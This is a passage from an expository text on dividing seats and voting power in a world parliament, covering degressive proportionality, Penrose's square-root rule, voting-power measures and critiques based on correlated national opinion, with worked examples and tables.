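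Moving the boundaries would not solve the problem. Słomczyński and Życzkowski show that a function meeting both conditions cannot contain any jumps. If two countries with almost the same population fall on either side of a jump, the larger one has distinctly more seats and therefore fewer people per seat. In 2025, Tanzania has 70.5 million people and the United Kingdom has 69.6 million. A boundary at 70 million would give Tanzania twice the votes for a population difference of 1.4 percent. Governments near a boundary would have strong reason to dispute their census results.

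Smaller steps between population bands make crossing a boundary matter less. The Inter-Parliamentary Union uses such a scale. Its statutes give each member parliament ten votes, plus up to 13 more depending on population. India and China are in the top band, above 300 million people, and have 23 votes each. Germany has 19, and a country of Tuvalu's size has ten. Each step adds one vote to a total of at least ten, so crossing a boundary never raises a country's votes by more than a tenth.

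This smooth scale gives population little weight. If all 193 UN members belonged to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, India would have about 0.9 percent of the votes, compared with 0.5 percent in the General Assembly. The scale shows that parliaments from all over the world can accept unequal votes. But the Union's resolutions are not binding, so large countries lose little by accepting a share of votes far below their share of population, and the United States is not a member.

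### Predicting what governments would accept

Bummel's plan and the Inter-Parliamentary Union's scale are so far apart that it would help to know where negotiations are likely to end. Rein Taagepera, who devised the cube-root model of assembly size, and Madeleine Hosli offer a prediction in *National Representation in International Organizations* (2006). Their equation for the number of seats of country i is:

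Sᵢ = S × Pᵢⁿ / ΣPⁿ

S is the total number of seats, Pᵢ is the country's population, and the sum in the denominator runs over all members. The exponent n determines how flat the scale is. At n = 1 seats are proportional to population, at n = 0 all countries have the same number, and anything in between meets both conditions of degressive proportionality. Taagepera and Hosli do not choose n freely. They calculate it from the number of members N, the number of seats S and the total population P:

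n = (1/log N − 1/log S) / (1/log N − 1/log P)

The exponent n in the formula is 0 when there are only as many seats as countries, because each country needs one. It is 1 when there are as many seats as people, because everyone could sit in person. Real assemblies fall between these extremes, and n rises with the number of seats.

Taagepera and Hosli report that the equation fits both the European Parliament and the voting weights in the EU's council of governments rather well over almost 40 years. It still fits reasonably well today. For 27 members, 720 seats and about 450 million people, n is 0.60, which would give Germany about 20 times as many seats as Malta. Germany actually has 16 times as many, partly because the treaties limit each country to between six and 96 seats.

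For 193 countries and 800 seats, the exponent n is about 0.28, which gives a much flatter distribution than a square root (an exponent of 0.5). Before rounding, India would get 15.6 seats, China 15.5, the United States 10.5, Nigeria 9.4, Germany 7.1 and Tuvalu 0.6. India would have about 2 percent of the chamber, a fifth of what Bummel gives it. A house of 2,000 would raise n to 0.40, so populous countries would benefit from a larger chamber.

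The prediction is uncertain because the evidence comes from one group of European countries, and a world parliament would have seven times as many member countries, with a far wider range of populations. The equation also fits the Inter-Parliamentary Union poorly. With the Union's number of members and roughly 2,400 votes, n should be about 0.43, and India should have over 150 times as many votes as a country of Tuvalu's size, but it has 2.3 times as many. Taagepera and Hosli could fairly answer that their equation is meant for bodies that distribute votes by population share, which the Union mostly does not do, but it is unclear whether a world parliament would. India and China might also refuse to join on the predicted terms, and the equation takes the list of members as given.

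### Whether a further win is worth less

A flat scale might be unfair even if governments accepted it. In *Optimal Apportionment*, Koriyama, Laslier, Macé and Treibich (2013) give the main theoretical reason to think that some flattening is right. They judge a voting rule by how often each citizen gets the decision she wants. Their key assumption is that each further win adds less to a citizen's well-being than the one before. On that assumption, total well-being is greatest when a country's weight rises with its population, but less than proportionally.

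The reasoning is easiest to follow if everyone within a country wants the same thing and countries take sides at random. On any proposal, the side that ought to win is the one whose supporters gain more in total. What a country gains is its population times the value of one more win to each citizen, so that is the weight it should have:

weight = population × value of one more win

Citizens of a heavily weighted country already win often, so another win is worth less to them, and their country should therefore have less weight per person. If every win were worth the same, weights should be proportional to population.

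The assumption determines which weights are better for Alda, Bero and Cima, the imaginary countries with 6, 3 and 1 million people. Under population weights and a simple majority, Alda wins every vote, while Bero and Cima each win only when they agree with Alda, which is half the time. Under equal weights, each country wins three quarters of the time. The average citizen wins 80 percent of votes under population weights and 75 percent under equal weights, so population weights are better if every win counts the same. Equal weights are better only if raising a citizen's share of wins from half to three quarters is worth more than one and a half times as much as raising it from three quarters to all.

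One more win may well matter a lot to people who lose half their votes and very little to people who nearly always win, but the difference is too small in a simple model to justify Bummel's formula. If well-being rises with the logarithm of the share of votes won, as it is often assumed to do with income, the value of one more win is inversely proportional to the share a citizen already wins. Citizens of a country with no influence still win half the time in this model, by luck, so they should have only twice the weight per person of citizens whose country wins every vote. Bummel's formula gives Tuvaluans about 4,000 times the weight of Indians, and one more win would have to be worth thousands of times more to a Tuvaluan to justify that.

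So the argument supports a mild bias towards small countries, much milder than two seats each. The argument is stronger for the persistent minorities that Christiano worries about, because they win well under half the time. But their claim comes from how often they lose, so a large country that always lost would have the same claim. The model also gives every decision equal weight, so it leaves out Christiano's point about unequal stakes.

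Such arguments also depend on how much voters value each additional representative. *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (Brill, Laslier and Skowron, 2016) studies committee elections in which each voter supports all the candidates of one party. If a voter values every additional member from her party equally, total satisfaction is greatest when the largest party gets all the seats. If the second member is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, total satisfaction is greatest when seats are divided proportionally by Jefferson's method. Satisfaction has to fall faster than that to justify degressive proportionality, in which smaller groups get more seats per person. With values of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, for example, seats should be roughly proportional to the square root of a group's size. Nobody has measured how quickly the satisfaction of real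 voters falls.

### Unequal votes

The obvious objection to all these formulas is that they make some people's votes count for more than others'. Müller (2024) calculates in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* that a vote in Malta can have almost ten times as much effect on the make-up of the European Parliament as a vote in Germany. Adding member countries makes this inequality worse if the smallest countries keep their six seats. Under the Cambridge Compromise, the ratio of a vote's weight in the smallest country to its weight in the largest would rise from 9.7 to 18.1 if the EU grew to 40 members.

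A parliament can lose authority if votes are unequal. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court argued in 2009 that a narrow majority in the European Parliament might not represent a majority of the Union's citizens. Müller reports that the court concluded that the EU could not become a full parliamentary democracy and that Germany must keep a veto on key policies. A court in India could make the same argument about a world parliament on much stronger grounds. In Bummel's assembly, the 160 smallest countries, with 21 percent of the world's people, would hold 401 of the 800 seats, a simple majority. This is still far from equal votes, but much closer than one vote per state, under which countries with 3.4 percent of the people could form a majority. The high thresholds in Bummel's plan would also prevent a simple majority of small countries from acting alone.

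Müller nevertheless defends extra seats for small countries. Politics in Europe is still mainly national, so members of the European Parliament have to connect national parties and voters with decisions in Brussels. A country needs enough members for its main parties to be present. Bummel's two seats rest on the same idea, which is a better reason for them than the declining value of wins. It justifies a few base seats for every country, but not a continuing reduction in seats per person as population grows among countries that already have room for several parties. On this argument, a formula like Bummel's is better than Taagepera and Hosli's curve, which would give India barely twice as many seats as Germany.

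Müller also proposes a way to keep small states' extra seats without distorting the balance between parties. Countries would fill their national seats as they do now, and the EU would add 75 to 100 seats for Europe-wide party lists. These would go first to parties that had won fewer national seats than their share of the total vote would give them. In one example, party A has 35 percent of the vote and 56 national seats, while party B has 33 percent and 60 seats. Of 20 Europe-wide seats, A gets nine and B gets one, so A leads by 65 to 61. Malta would keep its extra seats, but a Maltese vote would no longer count more than a German one in deciding which party is largest.

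A world parliament could not use this method at the start. The method needs parties that compete across borders and votes that can be added together, but many of the first delegates would come from national parliaments instead of elections. The pool of extra seats would probably also have to be much larger than in Europe, because almost half the seats in Bummel's chamber are allocated without regard to population.

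## The square-root rule and how it is derived

Most formulas that favour small states come from bargaining, or from a judgement about how many members a small country needs. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, derived one from probability. In a 1946 paper on voting in a world assembly, he proposed the **square-root rule**, which gives each nation power in proportion to the square root of its number of voters. India has 154,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, but under the rule it would have 393 times the power.

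Penrose had the General Assembly of the new UN in mind. *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (Machover, 2007) recounts that he, like many people at the time, hoped the UN would grow into a federal world government. The Cold War ended that hope, and scholars forgot the rule along with the rest of Penrose's theory. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) reports that the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented the main ideas in the 1960s, and that the mainstream literature hardly mentioned Penrose until the late 1990s.

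### One voter among millions

Penrose wanted every citizen to have the same chance of deciding a vote in the assembly. Citizens influence that vote in two steps. The majority in each country decides the country's position, and the country's representative then casts its whole vote for that position.

Suppose a country has five voters, and each tosses a coin to choose yes or no. Any one voter decides the national result if the other four split two against two. Four coins can fall in 16 ways, and six of these have two heads and two tails, so the chance is 6/16, or 37.5 percent. With 101 voters, the chance is about 8 percent.

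For any odd number of voters N, the chance that the other N − 1 split evenly is:

P = (N − 1)! / [((N − 1)/2)!² × 2^(N−1)]

The factorials are unmanageable for a real country, but Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for large factorials, reduces the expression to:

P ≈ √(2/(πN))

Quadrupling the number of voters therefore only halves each voter's chance of deciding the country's position. If every inhabitant votes, an Indian has about a 1 in 48,000 chance of deciding India's position, and a Tuvaluan has about a 1 in 122 chance of deciding Tuvalu's.

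The country must then decide the result in the assembly, so the two chances multiply:

citizen's influence = √(2/(πN)) × country's chance of deciding in the assembly

For this product to be the same everywhere, the country's chance has to be proportional to √N, which cancels the √N in the first factor. If all countries had equal power, a Tuvaluan would have 393 times the influence of an Indian, and if power were proportional to population, the ratio would be reversed.

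Penrose knew that real voters do not toss coins, but he argued in 1952 that voting is more random than it appears to the voter because nobody can easily predict a representative's future decisions. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, adds that the strength of the case for the rule depends on how far one accepts the assumptions that people vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, but people in the same country often think alike.

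### How many people a bloc vote misrepresents

A different calculation also leads to the square root. When a delegate votes yes for a whole country, the yes and no voters at home partly cancel out, so the delegate adds only the margin between them to world opinion. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2012) shows that if N people each vote by coin toss, the average margin is about √(2N/π). That is about 30,500 people in India and 78 in Tuvalu. Weighting each country by its average margin therefore makes its weight proportional to the square root of its population. If the assembly decides by simple majority, these weights also minimize the average number of people on the losing side, a result known as the second square-root law.

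Their example is a union of 100 million people, with one country of 49 million, three of 16 million and three of 1 million. The largest country supports a proposal by 25 million to 24 million, the small countries support it by two to one, and the middle-sized ones oppose it by three to one. Overall, only 39 percent of people are in favour. With weights proportional to population, the proposal passes by 52 to 48. With square-root weights of 7, 4 and 1, it gets 10 of 22 votes and fails.

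The square-root rule can also pass an unpopular proposal that population weights would reject. If a bare majority in each of the three middle-sized countries supports a proposal and everyone else opposes it, it passes under the square-root rule with 12 of 22 votes, although only 24 percent of the people want it. The square-root rule makes such mistakes rarer on average, and only if the coin-toss model holds, but no system of bloc votes can prevent them altogether.

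### The Penrose-Banzhaf measure

Penrose's rule is about power, so applying it takes a way of measuring power. The **Penrose-Banzhaf measure** is a country's chance of deciding the result if all the other countries vote by coin toss. To calculate it, list every group of other countries that might vote yes, including the empty group. Then count the groups that lose without the country and win with it. In an assembly of n countries:

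power = number of groups the country turns from losing to winning / 2^(n−1)

Suppose three countries, Alda, Bero and Cima, have six, three and one votes, and a proposal needs two thirds of the total, or seven votes, to pass. Alda can join four possible groups of yes voters: nobody, Bero alone, Cima alone, or both. Its six votes are not enough alone, but they turn each of the other three groups from losing to winning, so its power is 3/4. Bero changes the result only if Alda votes yes and Cima votes no, so its power is 1/4. Cima changes the result only if Alda votes yes and Bero votes no, so its power is also 1/4.

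| | Share of votes | Power at a simple majority | Power at two thirds | Share of total power at two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alda | 60% | 1 | 3/4 | 60% |
| Bero | 30% | 0 | 1/4 | 20% |
| Cima | 10% | 0 | 1/4 | 20% |

The gap can be even wider. Napel describes a council whose three members have 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal, so all three have the same power.

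Governments have overlooked this. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision took 12 votes. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004) point out in *Voting in the European Union* that Luxembourg had no power, even though it had a quarter of Germany's votes for a tiny fraction of its people. All the other countries had even numbers of votes, so their votes in favour could never total 11, the only number at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered.

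Penrose also showed that a country's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half its power. Even a country with no power, in Luxembourg's position, is therefore on the winning side half the time when every country votes by coin toss.

### Why the threshold matters

Square-root weights do not guarantee square-root power, because power also depends on the threshold. If a decision requires every vote, for instance, each country can block it, so all have equal power, whatever their weights. In general, raising the threshold moves power from large countries to small ones.

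In their 2004 paper, Życzkowski and Słomczyński looked for the threshold at which each country's share of the power matches its share of the votes. For the 25-member EU of 2004, they found an almost perfect match at 62 percent. Germany would have had 10.37 percent of the votes and 10.36 percent of the power, and Malta 0.72 percent of both. The combination of square-root weights and this threshold became known as the **Jagiellonian Compromise**, after their university in Kraków.

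Poland pressed hard for the square-root rule at the EU summit of June 2007 but won little support. Sweden had proposed similar weights in 2000, with a threshold of 71.57 percent, which Machover considers too high for voting power to follow the weights closely. The EU instead chose a rule that counts both states and population. The square-root rule has had more success in smaller organisations. In *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, Słomczyński and Życzkowski list several that have used it, including the International Mycological Association and the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for a democratic world federation.

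The best threshold falls as the number of countries grows. For a union of M countries, the 2012 paper gives the approximation:

best threshold ≈ 1/2 + 1/√(πM)

For 25 countries this gives 61.3 percent, close to the 62 percent from the detailed calculation. For the 193 UN members it gives 54.1 percent.

The approximation averages over imaginary unions with random populations, and the real world has two countries far larger than the rest. Życzkowski and Słomczyński also give a formula that uses actual populations:

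best threshold ≈ 1/2 × (1 + √(sum of populations) / sum of the square roots of populations)

For the UN's members in 2025, the result is 55.5 percent. Both formulas rest on the fact that when countries vote by coin toss, the total yes vote is usually close to half of the weight, and closer when there are more countries. The best threshold is one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, above one half, so about 16 percent of coin-toss proposals pass.

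The 193 countries can form too many different groups to list, but a normal curve closely approximates the combined vote of the smaller countries. If a motion needs 55.5 percent of the vote to pass, India would decide the outcome about 21 percent of the time and Tuvalu about once in 1,900 votes. Multiplying each figure by the chance that one citizen decides the country's position gives an Indian and a Tuvaluan the same chance of deciding the outcome, about 1 in 230,000, as Penrose intended.

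A simple majority would also work quite well. An Indian would then have about 7 percent more influence than a Tuvaluan. This fits a theorem Penrose outlined in 1952, that the ratio of any two members' power approaches the ratio of their weights as the number of members grows and the threshold stays at one half. His proof was faulty, but Lindner and Machover proved some special cases in *LS Penrose's limit theorem*. Chang, Chua and Machover tested the theorem by simulation in a second paper, *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (2005). Their results for the Penrose-Banzhaf measure supported the theorem at a threshold of one half but not at other thresholds.

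With a two-thirds threshold, countries' voting power would no longer be proportional to their weights. An Indian would have over 40 percent less influence than a Tuvaluan, and fewer than one proposal in a thousand would pass if votes were decided by coin toss. Many more would pass in practice because governments negotiate before they vote, but the unequal influence is a serious problem for a rule meant to make influence equal. Machover suggests that supporters of the rule in the EU should be flexible about the threshold, because anything between 55 and 69 percent is almost as fair there. That advice does not apply to an assembly of 193 countries. To keep citizens' influence equal with a two-thirds threshold for important decisions, a world assembly would have to give the largest countries more than square-root weights.

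### The result for the six countries

Each country's share of the votes is the square root of its population divided by the sum of the square roots of all 193 UN members' populations. That sum is about 828,000 on the 2025 figures.

| | Square root of population | Share of votes | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 38,260 | 4.62% | 17.8% |
| China | 37,630 | 4.54% | 17.2% |
| United States | 18,640 | 2.25% | 4.2% |
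| Nigeria | 15,410 | 1.86% | 2.9% |
| Germany | 9,170 | 1.11% | 1.0% |
| Tuvalu | 97 | 0.012% | 0.0001% |
| Ten largest states | 194,300 | 23.5% | 56.8% |
| Smallest 129 UN members | 258,600 | 31.2% | 8.7% |

The reference article *United Nations Parliamentary Assembly* has a table with slightly different shares: 4.89 percent for China, 4.60 for India and 2.34 for the United States. The table uses older population figures, from when China still had more people than India.

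India would have about half the share that Bummel's formula gives it and more than twice what Taagepera and Hosli's equation predicts. The 16 countries with more than 100 million people would have a smaller share of the votes than of the world's population, and all the others would have a larger one. As a group, the 129 smallest states would gain the most compared with their population. The 54 middle-sized states from Mexico to Kazakhstan would have the largest share, with 45 percent of the votes for about a third of the world's people. Tuvalu would have a much smaller share than the half a percent it has in the General Assembly today.

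These figures, like the rest of the calculations, are based on all inhabitants. Penrose's own version of the rule counts only voters, so countries with many children would get somewhat less under it.

### A rule for bloc votes

The most common mistake is to use the square-root rule to divide seats among countries whose delegates vote individually. The derivation assumes that each country casts a bloc vote. The rule gives India less weight than its population would because a bloc vote doesn't represent the hundreds of millions of Indians who may disagree with it. If India sends many delegates who vote individually, some of them can vote for those people, so the reason for reducing India's weight no longer applies.

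Penrose's method gives a different result if each delegate represents one district and votes as its majority wishes. A citizen's chance of deciding the district's position depends on the district's population, and each delegate has the same power in the assembly. Citizens in different districts so have equal influence if all districts have the same population, which means giving countries seats in proportion to population. With square-root seats in a house of 800, India would have 37 districts of about 40 million people and Germany nine of about 9 million, giving a German about twice the influence of an Indian. Equal influence in Penrose's sense is therefore not a reason to give small countries extra seats in such a house, though there may be other reasons.

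Whether a delegation votes as a bloc depends on its members' behavior as well as the written rules. Luther Martin, a delegate to the 1787 convention that drafted the US Constitution, was the first person known to have tried to measure voting power, according to Felsenthal and Machover. He feared that each state's members of the House of Representatives would always vote together and that the large states would combine against the small ones. These blocs never formed, because party, region and economic interest divided the members more than state borders did.

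In a world parliament, however, some governments might instruct their delegates to vote together. Penrose's 1946 paper included calculations for such a "resolute" bloc among voters who choose at random. In a house of 800 with seats by population, China has 138 delegates. If they always voted together while the other 662 each tossed a coin, China would lose fewer than one simple-majority vote in a million. In reality, the other delegates would form parties and alliances, which would greatly reduce this advantage. Cutting China to its square-root share of 36 seats would not remove the problem, because a bloc of 36 would still win about 90 percent of votes if the other 764 delegates tossed coins. The square-root rule equalises influence when every country votes as a bloc, but not when only some do.

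## Objections to the square-root rule when voters in a country think alike

Even if every country casts a bloc vote, the square-root rule equalises citizens' influence only if they decide independently of one another. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2016), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, call independence a restrictive assumption. People in one country follow the same news, choose among the same parties and often have the same economic interests, so many of them change their minds together. National majorities are then much larger than they would be if each citizen voted by tossing a coin, and a country's fair voting weight moves from the square root of its population towards the population itself.

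### How a shared mood changes the fair weight

If everyone in Alda (6 million people) and Cima (1 million) voted on each proposal by tossing a coin, the average margin between yes and no would be about 1,950 votes in Alda and 800 in Cima. Alda has six times as many people but would have only 2.4 times the margin, as the square-root rule assumes.

Now suppose each country also has a national mood, which sets the chance that any citizen votes yes. On each proposal, that chance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45 and 55 percent. Citizens still decide separately. The average margin is now 5 percent of the population, or 300,000 votes in Alda and 50,000 in Cima, a ratio of six to one.

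| | Average margin, coin tosses | Average margin, national mood | Chance that one citizen decides the national result, coin tosses | Same chance, national mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alda | 1,950 | 300,000 | 1 in 3,070 | 1 in 600,000 |
| Cima | 800 | 50,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 100,000 |
| India | 30,500 | 73 million | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 146 million |
| Tuvalu | 78 | 480 | 1 in 122 | 1 in 950 |

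If a shared national mood influences how people vote, a Tuvaluan is about 154,000 times as likely to decide Tuvalu's position as an Indian is to decide India's. To make up for that, India would need about 154,000 times Tuvalu's voting power, rather than the 393 times that the square-root rule gives it.

In *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, Kirsch (2007) calls weights fair if they keep the council's result as close as possible, on average, to a vote of the whole population. He proves that each country's weight should then equal its expected margin between yes and no votes. He allows any pattern of agreement within countries but assumes that opinions in different countries are independent.

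Even a very weak shared mood matters in a large country. If every voter in India decided by tossing a coin, the yes vote would typically fall about 0.001 percentage points from one half, so a shared swing of 0.01 points would affect the margin more than all the individual tosses combined.

### What election margins look like

If each voter decided by tossing a coin, elections would be much closer in large places than in small ones. Quadrupling the number of voters, n, would halve the typical percentage margin, so the margin would be proportional to n to the power −0.5. If shared moods dominated and were equally strong everywhere, the percentage margin would not depend on size, and the exponent would be 0.

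Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, estimated this exponent from real results. The best fit for state-level results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 was −0.16. They also tested elections to both chambers of US state legislatures, the US House of Representatives (1896 to 1992) and the US Senate, as well as European national elections (1950 to 1998). Margins shrank slightly with electorate size in some of these and hardly at all in others, and every exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5. They put the overall exponent at roughly −0.1, so quadrupling the electorate reduces the percentage margin by only about an eighth.

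They also checked whether shared swings explain the difference. For each presidential election, they removed the national swing from the results in the 435 congressional districts, then shuffled the districts at random into imaginary states to break up any state or regional pattern. The exponent was −0.494, almost exactly the coin-toss value of −0.5. The square-root rule would therefore work for a country made of unrelated districts, but districts in a real state such as California tend to vote alike.

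Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, had already developed models in which the spread of results falls more slowly as the number of voters grows than it would if each voter tossed a coin. One such model lets opinion swing at several levels, from the neighbourhood to the nation, so that people who live near each other agree more often than people who live far apart.

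An exponent of −0.1 for margins implies that a country's fair weight is proportional to its population to the power 0.9. India would then have about 47,000 times Tuvalu's weight. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend this rule because weights directly proportional to population are close to it and easier to explain.

This is strong evidence against the coin-toss assumption, though it comes from contests between parties or candidates in the United States and Europe. A world assembly would vote on proposals, which probably weakens the case for the square-root rule further. Parties adjust their programmes to win over voters in the middle, and this keeps elections close, but nothing moves opinion on a proposal towards an even split.

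### When agreement is weak

Large countries may be more diverse than small ones, so a single church or party would sway a smaller share of their people. Kirsch allows for this by letting the typical strength of the mood fall as population rises. If the strength falls as N to the power −α, where N is the population and α is below one half, the fair weight is proportional to N to the power 1 − α. The 0.9 rule corresponds to α = 0.1. The square-root rule holds only if the mood weakens at least as fast as the effect of the coin tosses.

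Voters can also influence each other without any common source of opinion. Kirsch borrows a model of magnets from physics, in which each voter tends to side with the average of all the others, and a parameter β measures the strength of this tendency. Below β = 1, margins are larger than if people voted independently (twice as large at β = 0.75), but they still grow only with the square root of population. Above β = 1, the country leans to one side or the other, and the margin is proportional to population. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, add that exactly at β = 1 the fair weight is proportional to population to the power 0.75.

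A modest amount of conversation between neighbours does not undermine the square-root rule, provided it is about equally strong in every country. But this version of the model predicts that percentage margins shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters, and Gelman and colleagues did not find this pattern. A model in which moods affect a whole country fits the evidence better.

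Kirsch and Langner show that national moods also limit what any weights can achieve. India casts the same bloc vote whether 51 or 70 percent of Indians support a proposal, so the council's margin can be far from the margin among the world's voters even with the best weights. The gap per person shrinks to zero as populations grow if everyone votes independently, but not if countries have national moods, and poorly chosen weights widen it. If one mood covers all countries, though, every way of dividing the weights works about equally well, because almost all the delegates vote the same way.

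### Weights that maximise total welfare

Penrose wanted citizens to have equal influence. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, ask instead which weights make people best off in total, and reach a similar formula. Under their formula, a country's weight is the number of citizens expected to agree with its representative's vote minus the number expected to disagree, with people who have more at stake counting for more. If stakes are equal and 62 percent typically agree while 38 percent disagree, the weight is 24 percent of the population.

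In one example, two countries have one inhabitant each and a third has three. Each person forms an opinion by tossing a coin, then gains one unit if the decision goes her way and loses one if it does not. If countries are weighted by population, the largest decides everything, and the total gain averages 1.5. The weights that give the highest average gain, 1.75, are 1, 1 and 1.5. In practice these amount to one vote per country, because any two countries can outvote the third. A minority then gets its way in two of the 32 possible patterns of opinion, compared with six under population weights.

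The result reverses if the three inhabitants of the largest country always agree. That country's expected surplus is then 3 instead of 1.5, so letting it decide alone produces an average gain of 3, compared with 2.5 from giving each country one vote.

Real countries lie between these cases, so Barberà and Jackson divide each population into blocks whose members always agree but which vote independently of each other. The expected margin is proportional to the size of a block times the square root of the number of blocks. If every block in the world has a million people, India's weight should be 4.2 times Germany's, as under the square-root rule. If every country has ten blocks, India's weight should be 17.4 times Germany's, which is the ratio of their populations.

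Two rival proposals for the EU's Council of Ministers match the extremes of this model. The Nice Treaty of 2000 gave large countries a smaller share of the voting weight than of the population, and a draft constitution of 2003 made weights proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson conclude that the choice between them depends on how opinions are distributed, which is an empirical question.

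The philosophers Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens also looked at how well citizens do, but they aimed for equality. They too arrived at the square root, according to Maaser and Napel's *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems* (2005). However, equality and total welfare can require very different weights once people in a country agree. With unanimous countries like Alda, Bero and Cima, population weights produce higher total welfare, but only one vote per country lets all citizens win equally often. Someone who cares mainly about equal success could therefore accept that voters think alike and still reject proportional weights.

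### Decisions on a scale

The square root also appears in a model of decisions with more than two options, such as setting the level of a tax. Maaser and Napel place every voter's preferred policy on a line from 0 to 1. Each country's delegate adopts the position of its median voter, the person with half the country on either side. The assembly then adopts the position of the pivotal delegate, who has less than half the total weight on each side. Citizens have equal influence if each has the same chance of being the median voter of the pivotal country.

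In a country of n people, each has a 1/n chance of being the median voter, so for everyone to have equal influence, the country's chance of being pivotal should be proportional to n. If voters are independent, a large country's median varies less from one issue to the next than a small country's, and usually lies near the middle of the assembly, where decisions are made. Its chance of being pivotal is therefore roughly proportional to √n even when all countries have equal weight, and a weight of √n makes it roughly proportional to n.

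Maaser and Napel tested the square-root rule by simulation. They set each country's voting weight at its population to the power α, so that α = 0.5 is the square-root rule, and ran 10 million simulations for each of several values from 0 to 1. For 15 or more countries with evenly spread sizes, the best α was between 0.48 and 0.50. When countries were very similar in size, or when there were many small countries and one or two large ones, the best α was sometimes close to 0, but it was 0.5 again with 100 countries. For the 25-member EU and the US Electoral College, 0.5 was also the best of the values they tried.

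These results depend on a 50 percent threshold. At the EU's threshold of about 72 percent, delegates from large countries were pivotal less often than equality requires, because being near the middle is no longer an advantage when a proposal needs support from well beyond the middle.

They also depend on independent voters. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, add a national component to each voter's preferred policy. If preferences follow a normal distribution, their result gives this fair weight for a country of n people:

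weight ∝ n × √(B + πW/(2n))

B is the variance of opinion between countries, meaning how far national moods differ, and W is the variance among individuals within a country. If B is zero, the weight is proportional to √n. If B is large enough, the other term disappears and the weight is proportional to n. Entering the 2025 populations shows how little B it takes:

| B as a share of W | India's fair weight relative to Germany's | India's fair weight relative to Tuvalu's |
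|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 393 |
| One millionth | 17.3 | 12,000 |
| One ten-thousandth | 17.4 | 95,000 |
| One hundredth | 17.4 | 153,000 |
| Population ratio | 17.4 | 154,000 |

Kurz and colleagues simulated the US states and the 28-member EU and found the same sensitivity. The best exponent started at about 0.5 and rose close to 1 while B was still a few millionths of W. It did not reach 1 because, with so few members, a small change in weights often doesn't change which groups of members can form a majority.

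The threshold also matters less when voters in a country share a national mood. In a later paper, Maaser and Napel found that a proportional rule then does better than square-root rules at any threshold from 50 percent up. Their rule makes a country's Shapley-Shubik index, rather than its weight, proportional to its population. This index is the country's chance of completing a winning majority if countries join in random order.

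### Judging a constitution in advance

Supporters of the square-root rule know that voters do not choose independently, as if by tossing coins. Gelman and colleagues report that Felsenthal and Machover defend their measure as a general rule that does not depend on particular elections. A constitution should last for generations, and the people who write it cannot know who will agree with whom. Maaser and Napel make a similar case. They imagine the designers behind a veil of ignorance, with no reason to favor one pattern of agreement over another, and conclude that the designers should treat voters as independent.

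This argument holds for particular voting patterns, which Gelman and colleagues agree a constitution should ignore. They point out that nobody wants to give Utah extra electoral votes for reliably supporting one party. Likewise, a world assembly should not lower a country's weight just because its people happen to be divided this decade.

But the coin-toss model also assumes a particular pattern of opinion, and an extreme one. It implies that practically every vote in India would end within a hundredth of a percentage point of a tie. People who know nothing about Indian opinion have no reason to be so sure of that. They could just as well treat every yes share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which Kirsch shows leads to proportional weights instead of square-root ones.

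The economist Dennis Leech defends the rule by appealing to voters' rights. He argues that every voter is free to vote either way, so each possible combination of votes should count equally. Gelman and colleagues reply that voters can be treated equally without counting every combination equally. In the example of national moods, every citizen has the same freedom and the same chance of voting yes, yet lopsided results are far more common than in the coin-toss model. Designers can know that people in a country tend to agree without knowing what they will agree on.

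Kirsch accepts that voters are correlated and still prefers the square root for long-lived constitutions. He argues that patterns of correlation change within a few years, and that churches, parties and unions are losing influence, at least in the West. This argument is weak because, by his own theorem, the mood in a large country would have to almost vanish before the square root became fair. The general pattern also looks stable, since the congressional elections that Gelman and colleagues studied span almost a century. Kirsch adds that small countries need more protection from large ones than the reverse, but that is a reason to favour small countries deliberately and is unrelated to equal influence.

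The square root is no safer than proportional power when it is unclear which model of voting is right. If power is proportional to population but voters act as if tossing coins, an Indian has 393 times the influence of a Tuvaluan. If power follows the square root but national moods dominate, the Tuvaluan has the advantage by about the same factor. An exponent of 0.75 would limit the error to a factor of about 20 either way, but the election results fit the national-mood model so clearly that there is little reason to compromise.

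The best remaining argument for the square-root rule is that an assembly may choose to treat its members' citizens as one public, regardless of their differences. Kurz and colleagues accept that there may be moral reasons to assume no differences between countries, but they warn that independence among voters is a "knife-edge" assumption that needs special justification. They make no recommendation for the EU.

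### Bloc votes in a world assembly

The case for near-proportional weights is probably stronger for the world than for the EU. UN members differ more in income, religion and political system than EU members do, and differences far smaller than these would undermine the square-root rule. The table compares the shares of a bloc vote under the square-root rule and the 0.9 rule.

| | Square-root rule | 0.9 rule | Share of world population |
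|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4.6% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| China | 4.5% | 14.1% | 17.2% |
| United States | 2.3% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Nigeria | 1.9% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Germany | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Tuvalu | 0.012% | 0.0003% | 0.0001% |
| Ten largest states | 23.5% | 50% | 56.8% |
| Smallest 129 UN members | 31.2% | 12% | 8.7% |

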